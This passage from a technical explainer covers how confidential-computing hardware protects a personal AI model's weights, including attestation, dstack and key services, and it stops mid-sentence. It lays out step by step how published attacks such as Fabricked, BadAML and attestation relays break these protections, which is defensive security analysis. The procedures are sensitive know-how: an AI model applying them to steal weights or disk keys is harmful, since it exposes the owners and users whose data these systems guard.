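Some early attacks on SEV-SNP extracted information from encrypted memory without breaking the encryption. SEV-SNP stopped the hypervisor from writing to a confidential virtual machine's memory but still let it read the ciphertext. The processor encrypted memory in 16-byte blocks, and the same value at the same address always produced the same ciphertext. The hypervisor could therefore tell when a value changed and when it changed back.

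Suppose a program writes 1 to some memory address whenever an intermediate number is positive, and 0 otherwise. The host operator sees the ciphertext there switch between two patterns. Anyone who knows the program can work out which pattern stands for which value, and so learns something about the data after each step. Two attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, used this method on neural networks to leak weights and users' inputs.

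AMD later responded with ciphertext hiding, a feature of its fifth-generation EPYC server processors. When the hypervisor tries to read a protected page, it gets a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. The attack now matters mainly for models that run on older AMD processors or on newer ones whose operator has left the feature off.

### Fabricked

Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, gave the host operator far more than hints about the data. It used only software to leave the ownership table empty.

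AMD builds its server processors from several small chips. An internal network called Infinity Fabric carries requests between them, following rules that assign some addresses to memory and others to devices, such as a USB controller. Schlüter and colleagues found that they could not change the memory rules at any stage. But the motherboard firmware sets the device rules, because it knows which devices the board has. It is then supposed to ask the security processor to lock them. The attack goes as follows:

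1. The host operator installs modified motherboard firmware that skips two requests to the security processor. One locks the device rules, and the other reports that start-up is complete. When the researchers left out only the first, the machine restarted. When they left out both, it started normally with the rules unlocked.
2. Just before turning on SEV-SNP, the hypervisor adds a device rule that covers the addresses of the ownership table. The rule leads to a place where no device answers.
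3. The security processor writes the table's first entries. For requests from this processor, Infinity Fabric checks the device rules before the memory rules, so it sends the entries to the missing device and they vanish. The security processor notices nothing and reports that SEV-SNP is on.
4. The hypervisor restores the old rule. The table in memory still holds whatever the hypervisor had left there, which in the experiment was all zeros.

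Some entries in the table protect the table itself. The host operator now controls those entries too, so the hypervisor can rewrite the table and give itself permission to change any page.

The pages are still encrypted, so the attacker needs the security processor to decrypt them. It will do so in AMD's debugging mode, which is turned on by a single bit in each virtual machine's records. A genuine quote would reveal that bit to the owner, so the attacker changes the bit only after she has checked the quote. The records are encrypted as well, but the hypervisor can overwrite the block containing the bit with arbitrary ciphertext, which decrypts to effectively random data and turns debugging on half the time. In 1,006 trials, the attack needed 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds on average, and never more than 21 attempts. The virtual machine cannot detect the failed attempts. Once debugging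 is on, the security processor decrypts any memory the hypervisor requests, including the disk key.

A second version of the attack works before the key arrives. The attacker starts the software that the owner approved and copies its encrypted measurement from the virtual machine's records. The attacker then starts altered software and overwrites its measurement with the copy. In every attempt, the security processor signed a quote for the approved software while the altered software ran.

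In the example, all five members of the key service would receive a genuine AMD signature over the right measurements. Each would then have good reason to release its share, so their independence would not help. Fabricked defeated all three protections that the ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, argues a private AI service needs together: data that nobody can copy off the machine, software that is exactly what the user expects, and proof of this that the user can check from outside.

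The researchers tested one AMD Zen 5 processor, on a motherboard that accepts modified firmware. They did not try the attack on a cloud provider's machines, partly for fear of disabling them. Many motherboards refuse firmware that their maker has not signed, but AMD's design does not depend on that check. Large providers often have their own boards made, and an anonymous node operator can buy a board without the check.

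### Which flaws the updates closed

The immediate fault was an omission. AMD's security processor never checked whether the motherboard firmware had locked the device rules. The researchers proposed that it check the lock, or set the lock itself, and then rebuild its own map of memory before turning on SEV-SNP. They also wanted its memory requests to follow the memory rules first, as those of the main processor already do, but could not tell whether that would take new hardware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as a missing lock verification and lists these updates for its server processors:

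| EPYC series | AMD released the fix | Lowest safe firmware value in a quote |
|---|---|---|
| 7003 | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, with mitigation bit 4 |
| 8004 and 9004 | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
| 9005 | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

AMD rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10 for severity, counting only a loss of integrity. That score seems too low for an attack that let its discoverers read any part of a virtual machine's memory.

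The last column matters most to the owner. A host operator who wants to steal the weights will not install the update, and the owner cannot install it for them. But a quote contains the firmware version, so her key service can refuse any machine below the minimum. If the service accepts every quote with a valid AMD signature, the update does not protect her. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Intel's customers had the same problem in 2022, when vulnerable SGX machines still passed as trusted months after researchers had published the flaws.

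The model's owner also has to learn about the flaw in time. The researchers told AMD on 3 August 2025, and motherboard makers received the first update in November, but AMD didn't publish its bulletin until 14 April 2026. For more than four months, model owners had no public reason to demand a fix that motherboard makers already had. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure is awkward because cloud providers, who may themselves be the attackers, have to install patches before their customers hear of the danger.

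A second attack through Infinity Fabric corrupts the security processor's use of memory in another way. Other attacks use different parts of the chip. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues used software on the host to alter a confidential virtual machine's stack pointer, which a running program uses to find its temporary data and the place to continue after each subroutine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates this flaw low or medium severity, depending on the scoring system, and announces firmware updates. AMD also released updates for the bug described in its *Stale Translation Lookaside Buffer (TLB) Entry Vulnerability*, which let one virtual machine reuse another's address translations.

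In February, AMD (2026) listed another flaw in how SEV-SNP initialises the ownership table. It also listed a flaw that could let an attacker replace the security firmware with an older version, which could bring back faults that earlier updates had removed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) puts attacks that use equipment attached to the memory wiring outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and AMD plans no update against them.

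None of this shows that Intel is safer. Schlüter and colleagues also tried to examine Intel's equivalent checks, but gave up because Intel keeps them secret. They could study AMD's because AMD had published much of the code. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, considered malicious motherboard firmware in a review of TDX and found no weakness there, but complained about missing documentation. Intel's TEEs have had their own side channels and attestation flaws. A shorter list of published attacks may only mean that fewer people could look for them.

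A confidential GPU doesn't protect the weights if the processor's protection is broken either. The weights pass through the virtual machine's memory on their way to the GPU, and the driver that encrypts them runs there. A host operator who can read that memory can copy the weights before they leave, or take the disk key and decrypt the stored file.

The owner's software can also undo the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that compromised the privacy of a Meta service for processing messages inside TEEs. They came from inputs the system failed to measure or validate, and Meta fixed them before launch.

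### Moving trust to the chipmaker

End-to-end encryption gives users a mathematical guarantee that the company carrying their messages cannot read them. In September 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published Portnoy and Klosowski's *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026). Portnoy and Klosowski doubt that TEEs solve the problem of keeping messages private from the company when AI features run on its server. They worry less about AI features that run on the user's own device. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* reports that researchers similarly found that TEEs cannot match the strict guarantees of end-to-end encryption.

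Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that a trusted execution environment (TEE) separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. This appeals to an owner who distrusts her host. But she now depends on AMD or Intel to have designed the chip correctly, to guard their signing keys, and to resist a government that wants them to cheat. If she uses a confidential GPU, she depends on NVIDIA as well. If each of two chipmakers has an independent 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance that at least one fails is 9.75%.

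Supporters compare TEEs with the services most people use now, whose providers can read everything but promise not to. Meta introduced a TEE-based private mode for its WhatsApp assistant in May 2026, and *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* stresses that the system's design protects those chats, whereas users previously had only contractual terms. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, published on the forum of the blockchain developer Flashbots, points to wide adoption: Apple uses TEEs in its cloud, Signal uses them to match contacts, and TEEs build 40% of Ethereum's blocks. Adoption is weak evidence of secrecy, though, because theft of data from a TEE can go unnoticed. The contents of an Ethereum block also become public within seconds, so a flaw discovered a year later would expose little.

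A more practical response is to reduce what users must trust without checking. The software company sol pbc offers a journal whose AI model can run on Microsoft's confidential machines. *Confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the user's own device checks evidence from AMD and NVIDIA before sending anything, and sends nothing if a check fails. It also refuses firmware below a minimum version. The expected values are part of the app's open-source code, so the company cannot change them without releasing a new version that anyone can inspect. These checks protect well against a dishonest operator and old firmware, but they can't protect against a dishonest chipmaker because they rely on AMD's and NVIDIA's signatures.

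Both sides of the dispute want people to run the model on their own computers. The journal's makers offer the cloud service to people whose machines are too old. Those owners must realistically trust either a chipmaker or the host operator, and the operator is more likely to steal the model.

She can still limit how much she depends on any one chipmaker. If two members of her key service use Intel processors, two use AMD and one uses another maker's, a flaw in one brand exposes at most two of the five shares, and recovering the service's key takes three. The model itself can't be spread out as easily. It runs on one processor and perhaps one GPU, and a serious flaw in either can expose the weights.

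## Proving to a remote user what is running

The owner cannot inspect the rented machine that runs her model. Attestation gives her laptop and the members of her key service a signed set of hashes to check. The steps below follow dstack, a TEE framework that Zhou and colleagues designed, on Intel TDX, because dstack's code is public and outside auditors have examined part of it.

### Measuring each stage of start-up

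When a confidential virtual machine starts, each stage of its software hashes the next one before running it. TDX keeps the results in five registers. The first, MRTD, cannot change after launch. The other four, RTMR0 to RTMR3, are append-only, which means that software can add to them but cannot reset them. Phala, the company that develops dstack, gives this rule for adding an event to RTMR3:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ SHA-384(event))

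SHA-384 is a hash function that produces a 48-byte result, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value depends on all the events and their order.

If the host operator substitutes an altered Linux kernel, the firmware hashes that kernel before starting it, so RTMR1 already holds the wrong value when the kernel begins to run. The kernel could add further events, but finding one that returns the register to the approved value would take an infeasible amount of computation.

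The firmware is the first code to run, so nothing inside the virtual machine can measure it beforehand. Intel's own TDX software does that from outside. *TEE Attestation Guide for dstack Applications* assigns the registers as follows:

| Register | What records it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Intel's TDX module | The virtual machine's firmware |
| RTMR0 | The firmware | The virtual hardware, including processor count, memory size and devices |
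| RTMR1 | The firmware | The Linux kernel |
| RTMR2 | The kernel | The kernel's start-up options and the initial file system |
| RTMR3 | The initial file system | The application, this particular copy of it, and the source of its keys |

The start-up options include a hash of the main file system, which holds the operating system's programs. Linux checks the files against that hash, so RTMR2 also covers those files.

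For RTMR3, dstack hashes a compose file, which lists the containers (packaged programs) to run and their settings. In the example, one container holds the software that loads the 16 GB model. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) explains that dstack records this hash before it requests any keys. Otherwise, a machine could obtain the disk key and then choose which application to run.

### Checking the quote

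A program inside the virtual machine requests a quote and supplies 64 bytes of its own choice. The processor signs those bytes together with the five registers. The owner's laptop, or a member of her key service, then makes these checks:

1. It follows the signatures from the quote through Intel's certificates to Intel's root certificate, a copy of which it already has. It also checks that Intel has not revoked any certificate along the way. By June 2025 Intel had revoked several for key compromise.
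2. It confirms that debugging is off and that the processor's firmware is recent enough.
3. It compares MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 with values computed from the approved system image. A tool called dstack-mr computes these on any computer, given the processor count and memory size.
4. It recomputes RTMR3 from a log that the virtual machine sends with the quote. If the result matches, the log is accurate, and the laptop can look in it for the right compose file.
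5. It checks the 64 bytes.

The fourth check needs a log because RTMR3 includes an identifier for each running copy, which the owner cannot know in advance. The host operator sends her the log but cannot change it without detection, because an altered log would not produce the signed value.

### Tying the quote to a connection

A valid quote proves that the approved software is running somewhere. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues point out in *Separate but Together* that the owner also needs a guarantee that her encrypted connection ends inside the TEE.

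Without one, the host operator could start the approved software, save its quote, and set up a second, unprotected server. The second server would generate its own key pair and present the saved quote. The owner's laptop would find every register correct and send its prompts to the unprotected server.

To prevent this, the approved software generates a pair of keys for TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, and puts the public key or its hash in the 64 bytes. The laptop accepts the connection only if the other side proves that it holds the matching private key. The second server can copy the quote but not the private key, which stays inside the TEE.

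The technique is called RA-TLS and comes from *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), where it was designed for Intel's SGX. It puts the attestation quote in the certificate that a server already sends when a connection opens, so developers hardly have to change their TLS software. Dstack does the same and adds the event log.

The arrangement fails if the private key leaks. Trail of Bits found that Meta's WhatsApp service produced attestation reports with no timestamp and no nonce (a random value that the user's device chooses for each connection). An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have kept its report and TLS keys and impersonated the service indefinitely. A nonce makes an old report useless, but it doesn't help if the attacker can still get new reports from the genuine machine.

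### Adding the GPU

The Intel quote does not cover the GPU that receives the weights. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs have their own signing keys and produce a separate report, which contains measurements of the GPU's firmware and a nonce from whoever requested the report.

Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU don't prove that the two chips are working together. A host operator could attach the owner's virtual machine to an unprotected GPU and fetch a report from a genuine confidential GPU in another rack. Both signatures would pass, and the weights would go to the unprotected GPU.

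Software inside the virtual machine has to make the link, because it communicates with the GPU. NVIDIA's driver has already agreed on an encryption key with one particular GPU. The software can request the report over that encrypted connection and refuse to load the weights if the report fails. It can then fill the quote's 64 bytes with two 32-byte hashes, one of the report and one of the TLS key. The owner's laptop checks both signatures and both hashes, and uses the measurements to confirm that the software making the link is the version she approved.

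Dstack already links two attestations in a similar way on Google's cloud, although the second comes from a virtual security chip rather than a GPU. Phala's verifier requires the chip's report to contain a hash of the Intel quote, and rejects the machine unless both the report and the quote pass.

GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) describes a flaw in Constellation, Edgeless Systems' software for running clusters of confidential machines. Constellation tied the connection's key to a machine's security chip but not to the measurements in that chip, so a privileged insider at the cloud provider could have added their own machine to a customer's cluster.

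### From a hash to the published source

A matching hash shows that the machine is running a particular file, but not that the file was built from the source code that the owner or her advisers read. Two people who compile the same source often get different files, because build tools insert dates, folder names and other details of the computer. A supplier could hide a back door in the finished program and blame the mismatch on these details.

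A reproducible build produces exactly the same file for everyone who compiles the same source. Dstack's build runs inside a container to keep the tools and settings the same. Its attestation guide gives the commands for rebuilding version 0.5.4 from a fixed revision of the source and computing the four register values that should result.

Few owners will rebuild an operating system, but they benefit if even one independent person does so and publishes the hashes, since anyone who doubts the result can repeat the build. Somebody must still read the source code, and according to the guide, reviewers should cover the application, the firmware, the Linux kernel and the file systems. That is far more code than one person can check, so most owners will rely on the reputation of widely used components.

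A reproducible system image can also load a program that nobody has reproduced. Compose files often refer to a container by a label such as "latest", and whoever controls the online store of containers can attach that label to a different program. zkSecurity found that dstack hashed the compose file but not the containers, so the machine could load the new program and still produce the same quote. Referring to each container by its hash prevents this. The auditors advised dstack to reject any container listed without a hash. Phala instead agreed to state in its documentation that hashes are required, so the owner has to check the compose file herself.

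### Unmeasured inputs

Measured software can still do harm if it acts on unmeasured input. An operating system needs a description of the hardware, and in a virtual machine the host supplies it as ACPI tables. These tables contain small programs in a language called AML. The host passes the tables to the virtual machine's firmware, which passes them to the kernel. The kernel then runs the AML programs with access to all of the virtual machine's memory.

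In *BadAML*, Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025) used these tables to run code of their choice in confidential virtual machines under both Linux and Windows. The code runs with kernel privileges, attestation does not reveal it, and the attack works on any make of processor (University of Tokyo, 2025). In the example, hostile AML could copy the disk key from memory and send it to the host while the quote still showed the approved software.

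The researchers' remedy confines AML to memory that it can safely use. They tested it on 18 kinds of confidential machine from cloud providers. In April 2026, the confidential computing company Privasys proposed a Linux patch, *ACPI* (2026), that similarly stops AML from reading or writing private memory. Edgeless Systems had fixed the problem in March in version 1.18.0 of Contrast, its software for confidential containers. According to GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), the flaw affects confidential computing set-ups that use ACPI in general, not just Contrast.

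Measuring the tables would also expose a change, if the verifier knows what they should contain. Working that out takes some effort because unaltered tables vary with the machine's processors, memory and devices. Meta's WhatsApp service originally did not measure the tables. According to Trail of Bits, a malicious hypervisor could have used them to add fake devices that read the virtual machine's memory.

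### What auditors found in dstack

Phala hired the security firm zkSecurity to examine dstack, and two consultants did the work from 26 May to 13 June 2025. They reviewed the code for attested connections, the service that requests quotes inside the virtual machine, the set-up tool, and the files that define the system image. They reported 14 findings: one of high severity, seven medium, four low and two informational.

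The most serious mistake was the choice of firmware configuration. The standard virtual firmware has two configurations for TDX, and dstack used the one whose documentation still treats the hypervisor as trusted. Attestation could not have caught this, because the quote would have matched the approved hash even though the approved firmware was not designed to resist the host operator. Phala switched to the other configuration.

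Several findings involved ways for the host to access the virtual machine. The production image included a helper program that lets a host read files and run commands in a virtual machine. Starting it in the obvious way would have changed the measurements, and the machine's configuration blocked the other route the auditors tried, but they considered that barrier brittle. Phala removed the program. During set-up, the virtual machine also copied files from a folder it shared with the host. The host could replace one of these files with a link to the virtual machine's memory, some of which might then leak through error messages. Phala also fixed this flaw.

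Two more errors were in the code that checks quotes. It ignored Intel's list of revoked certificates, and it tested only one of eight bits that should all be zero in a production machine. The other seven had no use yet, so nobody could exploit the second error. Phala corrected both.

The company answered some other findings mainly with documentation, which leaves work for the owner:

- The host could replace an application's encrypted settings, because anyone can obtain the key that encrypts them. The compose file limits which settings the host can change, so the owner should allow as few as possible and have her application check them. Phala also planned to add built-in authentication.
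- The key service in dstack's test set-up released keys without checking the compose file's hash. A host could add a start-up script that copied the application's secrets. RTMR3 recorded the change, but the service never compared it with an approved value.
- Two configuration files were missing from the measurements. Phala explained in its documentation why it considered measuring them unnecessary.

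The host could also read the containers' logs, which for a personal model might include prompts if the runtime logs them. Phala planned to turn the logs off by default in production images.

The audit left dstack's key service and the procedures around it largely unreviewed. It also did not fully review Phala's quote-checking library, a rewrite of Intel's original, although both quote-checking errors were there. zkSecurity recommended separate audits of the key service and the library. Until someone does them, an owner has less reason to trust the code that decides whether to release her disk key than the code that runs afterwards.

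### A genuine quote from another machine

Even perfect measurements show only what is running, not whose machine it is running on. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined two protocols for attested connections, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Both replace the usual proof of a server's identity with a quote. An attacker on the network can therefore redirect a connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE.

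The redirection does no harm as long as the other machine's TEE is secure. But an attacker who has stolen the attestation key of a single machine anywhere in the world can use that machine to produce convincing quotes for any software and receive connections meant for all the others. This is called a diversion attack. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) gives Foreshadow, an earlier attack on Intel processors, as one way to obtain such a key.

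Dstack's design is based on RA-TLS, but its clients also check that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate. How well this check protects against diversion depends on how carefully the authority decides which machines get certificates.

In a relay attack, the attacker takes a genuine quote from the right machine and gets the user to accept it on the attacker's connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied protocols that send the quote during the handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on encryption keys. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven choices for what the quote should contain, and found all seven insecure.

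| Contents of the quote's free field | Used by |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI service, originally |
| A separate attestation nonce | |
| The early exporter | |
| The server's public key | |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, and Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF draft |

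A nonce alone fails because the attacker can forward it to the genuine machine and pass back the quote. The early exporter is a number that both sides compute from the client's first message. It contains no secret, so it adds little. Including the public key helps unless the attacker has the matching private key, perhaps through a software bug or because someone supplied the key from outside the TEE. The attack on the most widely used combination then works like this:

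1. The owner's laptop opens a connection and sends a fresh nonce. The attacker intercepts it.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to the real virtual machine, which returns a new quote containing the nonce and its public key.
3. The attacker passes the quote to the laptop and uses the stolen private key to sign the laptop's handshake.
4. The laptop finds a fresh, genuine quote and a valid signature. It now shares encryption keys with the attacker and sends its prompts there.

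A single theft of the private key thus exposes later conversations, even though the user demands a fresh quote each time.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. The flaw in Cocos AI, a system for running AI in TEEs, scored 7.5 out of 10 for severity, against 5.9 for Fabricked. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that attested connections are among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The scores exaggerate the difference, because Fabricked lets the host read the virtual machine's memory directly, while this relay attack first requires a stolen key. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) records no known exploitation of the flaw in Cocos AI.

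*TEE Anchor* (2026) takes a more moderate position. It assumes that an attacker can obtain the necessary keys only through a physical attack, so a user who knows that a trustworthy organisation holds the machine faces little risk. Sardar and colleagues reply that keys can leak without physical access. They mention a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while reporting success. Keys generated from such numbers may be predictable. Even if the assumption holds, an owner who rents from a stranger is still exposed to physical attack, because the stranger has the machine.

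The researchers first disclosed the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI published an advisory the following March, and its *TLS and TEEs* acknowledges the finding that neither its own product nor the others in the table achieved even the weakest form of binding. In July the Consortium's project closed its code repository, the IETF draft was withdrawn, and Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast. In September Privasys, whose products had the same flaw, moved attestation to after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable that month. Meta issued a new version of its white paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp*, on 20 October.

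The IETF has set up a working group called SEAT for attested connections. According to Sardar (2026), it is the first IETF working group whose charter requires formal analysis. The group has not settled whether attestation should happen during the handshake or after it. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* lists a draft for each approach, both updated in September 2026.

*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes the later method. After the handshake, both sides can derive a number from the secret keys they now share, and the attestation depends on that number. In a relay attack, the attacker shares one set of keys with the laptop and another with the genuine machine, so the two numbers differ and the laptop rejects the quote.

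This stops relays but doesn't by itself show the owner whose machine she has reached. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes TLSLatch, which ties the attestation to the current connection and keeps the ordinary check of the server's identity. It requires no changes to existing applications or certificates. For a personal model, the identity key could be stored on the encrypted disk, so only a machine that had received the disk key could use it. An attacker who deceived the key service would get the identity key too.

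Attestation after the handshake also leaves a short period when the connection is open but the laptop has not yet checked the server. In the IETF's *SEAT* meeting notes, Paul Wouters asks how to stop an application from using the connection during that time. The owner's software has to hold back the first prompt until the check succeeds, and a quote from the server cannot prove that the software waited.

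## Releasing keys under rules no single party controls

A quote shows the key service what a machine is running. Someone still has to decide which software may receive the disk key, and change that decision when the runtime needs an update. Dstack records these decisions in smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain. Anyone can read a contract's records, and the blockchain's many computers reject any change that breaks the contract's rules. Dstack's key service, dstack-KMS, reads the contracts before it gives a machine any keys.

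### One root key and the keys made from it

Processors with TEEs can already encrypt stored data by themselves. An SGX chip derives the encryption key from a secret inside that chip. Zhou and colleagues object that only that one machine can then read the data, and that nobody can replace the chip's secret if it leaks, even after the vendor has fixed the flaw. Dstack-KMS instead generates a random root key that belongs to no particular chip. It computes all other keys from it with a key derivation function (KDF):

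disk key = KDF(root key, application identifier, instance identifier)

An instance is one running copy of an application. The same inputs always give the same key, so the service doesn't have to store a disk key for each customer. Anyone who has the root key can compute all the derived keys, but someone who has only one derived key cannot feasibly work out the root key or another customer's key.

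| Derived key | Specific to | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Disk key | One instance of the application | Unlocks the weights and stored memory |
| Settings key | The application | Decrypts passwords and other private settings that the owner sends |
| Signing key | The application | Signs messages and payments for the model |
| Certificate key | The application | Issues certificates for encrypted connections |

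In their early draft, Zhou and Yin also included the hash of the application's code in the derivation, so every update would have changed the keys. In the version that zkSecurity audited, the application keeps its first identifier through updates. An updated model can therefore open its old disk, but so can any other program added to the application's approved list.

### From power-on to readable weights

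Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* explains that two contracts control the release of keys. Phala runs a shared contract that lists the key service's nodes and the approved versions of dstack's operating system. The model's owner has her own application contract, which lists the compose files and machines she has approved. To change it, she signs a transaction with her wallet, which holds her private key for the blockchain. Phala's servers can read her contract but can't write to it.

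The example model then starts like this:

1. The owner signs a transaction that creates her application contract. The transaction also enters the hash of her compose file and the identifier of the rented machine.
2. The host operator starts the confidential virtual machine, which goes through the measured start-up described earlier.
3. The virtual machine connects to the key service at an address that the host supplies. The host could supply the address of a fake service, so each side checks the other's quote.
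4. A node of the key service checks Intel's signatures and reads both contracts. It continues only if they list the operating system, the compose file's hash and the machine.
5. The node derives the application's keys and sends them over the encrypted connection.
6. The virtual machine unlocks its data disk and adds a "system ready" entry to RTMR3.
7. It decrypts the settings and starts the containers. One of them reads the 16 GB of weights from the disk and loads them into the GPU.

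On the first start the disk is empty, and the virtual machine formats it with the new key. The owner then sends her weights over an attested connection. She never receives the disk key, which matters if she later loses access to her contract.

The compose file's hash covers the list of containers, any start-up script, the names of the settings that the application may read, and whether outsiders can see the logs. Changing any of these requires a new approval.

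The list of machines reduces the danger of a diversion attack, in which someone uses one machine's stolen attestation key to impersonate others. A quote signed with a key stolen from an unlisted machine should fail step 4, because it traces back to that machine. An owner can switch this check off and accept any device, which makes the model easier to move but removes that protection.

### A copied root key or a split one

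Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to run the key service. In the simpler design, the first node generates the root key and copies it to each additional node after checking that node's attestation. Any surviving node can then serve every customer. In the second design, the nodes split the root key using Shamir secret sharing, so an attacker must compromise a threshold number of nodes to recover the key.

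The nodes have to derive keys without assembling the root key, so that it stays split. One known method reuses the arithmetic of threshold decryption. Suppose the root key is 7, the shares are 12, 4 and 9 as before, and hashing the application's identifiers gives a number h. Members 1 and 3 return h¹² and h⁹, and the virtual machine combines them into h⁷, which it hashes to get the disk key. Another application would start from a different h, so its key would be unrelated.

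The paper, from September 2025, says its authors had developed both versions. But Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* calls the root key "currently a single point of trust" and lists multi-party computation among future plans. That page is undated and covers only dstack-cloud, the edition for Google's and Amazon's clouds, so a version that splits the key may be running elsewhere. An owner should still assume that each node holds the whole root key unless the service's operators can show her otherwise.

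With five nodes and the same 5% risk for each, the chance of a leak is again 22.6% with whole copies and 0.12% with a three-out-of-five split. Here, though, a leak would expose every customer's disk. Zhou and colleagues write that they rely on TEEs only to measure the key service's code, not to keep the keys secure. That is true of the split version at most, because with whole copies, breaking one TEE is enough to expose the keys.

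Splitting a key takes more coordination. Sui, a blockchain with a key service run by a committee, publishes instructions for the ceremony that creates the shared key. Every member has to register and then send a message before the coordinator can finish, so one absent organisation holds up the rest. Lit Protocol, whose service runs customers' programs and holds their signing keys in TEEs, designed its current system, Chipotle, to replace a network of TEE nodes that had to coordinate with one another. It says the change made the service faster and cheaper.

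### What a new key can repair

Renewing the shares of a split root key leaves every application's keys unchanged. But if the root key itself may have leaked, the service has to replace it. In dstack, a transaction on the governance contract starts the replacement. The service generates a new root key and supports both keys for a handover period, while each application re-encrypts its data. The service then destroys the old key. A model that stayed switched off for the whole handover would lose access to its disk.

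The re-encryption has to cover the data itself. Dstack uses LUKS, the standard Linux format for encrypted disks, which encrypts the data with a random volume key and uses the derived key only to encrypt that volume key. Re-encrypting just the volume key under a new derived key takes moments, but a thief who already had the volume key could still read whatever the model wrote to the disk afterwards.

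As with any key change, neither measure protects a disk that somebody has already copied, and one old copy is enough to steal the weights.

The service also needs a way to detect when it should act. Zhou and colleagues admit that a broken TEE may show no signs of compromise, and they leave detection largely outside their design. They suggest, among other things, running decoy applications with known secrets and watching for anyone using those secrets. This would miss a thief who took only the disks of chosen victims, because the thief would not touch the decoys.

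### A key service with one operator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to host a key service that a single party controls. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own service, under the model owner's account. An intruder with administrator access to that account can edit the access policy to gain permission to decrypt the weights, and the provider can bypass the policy entirely.

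An owner can instead run the key service on her own machine. She then has to write or choose software that checks quotes correctly, protect the keys, and secure a connection over the internet. A third option is to run the service inside the TEE that runs the model. The key then never leaves the TEE, but some TEEs have no persistent storage, so the service would have to run without interruption and keep its keys in memory.

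| Place of the key | Who can change the release rule | What else can expose the key |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's key service | The account's administrators and the provider | A theft from either |
| Owner's own machine | The owner | A mistake in her quote checks, or a break-in |
| The model's own TEE | Whoever can replace the software there | A flaw in that TEE |
| Dstack, copied root key | The application contract's owner, and Phala for system images | A flaw in any one node's TEE |
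| Dstack, split root key | The same parties | Flaws in a threshold number of nodes |

Keeping the disk key on a machine at home deserves more attention as an option for one person with one model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service of a particularly risky model offline except when the model needs to decrypt its weights. A personal model needs its disk key only when it restarts, so the owner could keep the key on a small computer that stays unplugged for months and connect it only after a restart. An attacker would have little time to reach it. If the model restarts while the owner is asleep, travelling or ill, it stays down until she can connect the computer.

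A blockchain contract is more useful when the model must restart without her, or when other people rely on it and want to see who can change it. Someone can still edit the policy, but the edit leaves a public record.

### Approving a program that steals

Zhou and Yin describe how a dishonest developer could use updates to steal users' data. The developer deploys honest, open-source code, lets people entrust their data to it, switches to a version that copies the data out, then switches back. If only the key service sees these changes, the users never learn of them, so dstack requires every change of authorisation to start on the blockchain. Requiring approval from several signers doesn't solve the problem by itself, since they could approve the malicious version in private.

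In the example, the owner is the developer, and the danger is that somebody else can sign as her. A thief with her wallet's private key could approve a program that only sends the weights elsewhere, and add their own machine to the list. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted disk, which the host operator has. Every quote would be genuine and every check would pass, because the contract would list the thief's program as approved.

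An attacker could also exploit the shared contract. Software in the operating system records the compose file's hash in RTMR3, so a malicious operating system could record the approved hash and run something different. Whoever controls the list of approved system images could therefore work with a host operator to access any application's data. Even if an owner secures her own contract perfectly, she still depends on the people who control Phala's shared contract.

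The public record shows only that someone approved a new 32-byte hash, so readers still need the source code and a reproducible build.

### Lit Protocol's signers

Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* documents how a working service on dstack handles these approvals. Its application contract, on the Base blockchain, belongs to a multisignature wallet in which any two of four signers can approve a new version or remove an old one. The contract has no time delay, so an approval takes effect as soon as the signers carry it out. Phala's shared contract belongs to a separate wallet that needs two of three signatures.

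An update takes effect only if the signers approve it and it is separately deployed. If Lit's engineers deploy a version without approval, it starts but receives no keys.

Before signing, each signer is supposed to confirm that the program came from reviewed code in Lit's public repository, recompute the hash, and read what changed since the previous version. Recomputing the hash guards against what happened at Bybit, where the signers relied on a web page. Lit Protocol also explains how outsiders can check that the running version is on the list and see which signers approved it.

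Suppose that an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each signer:

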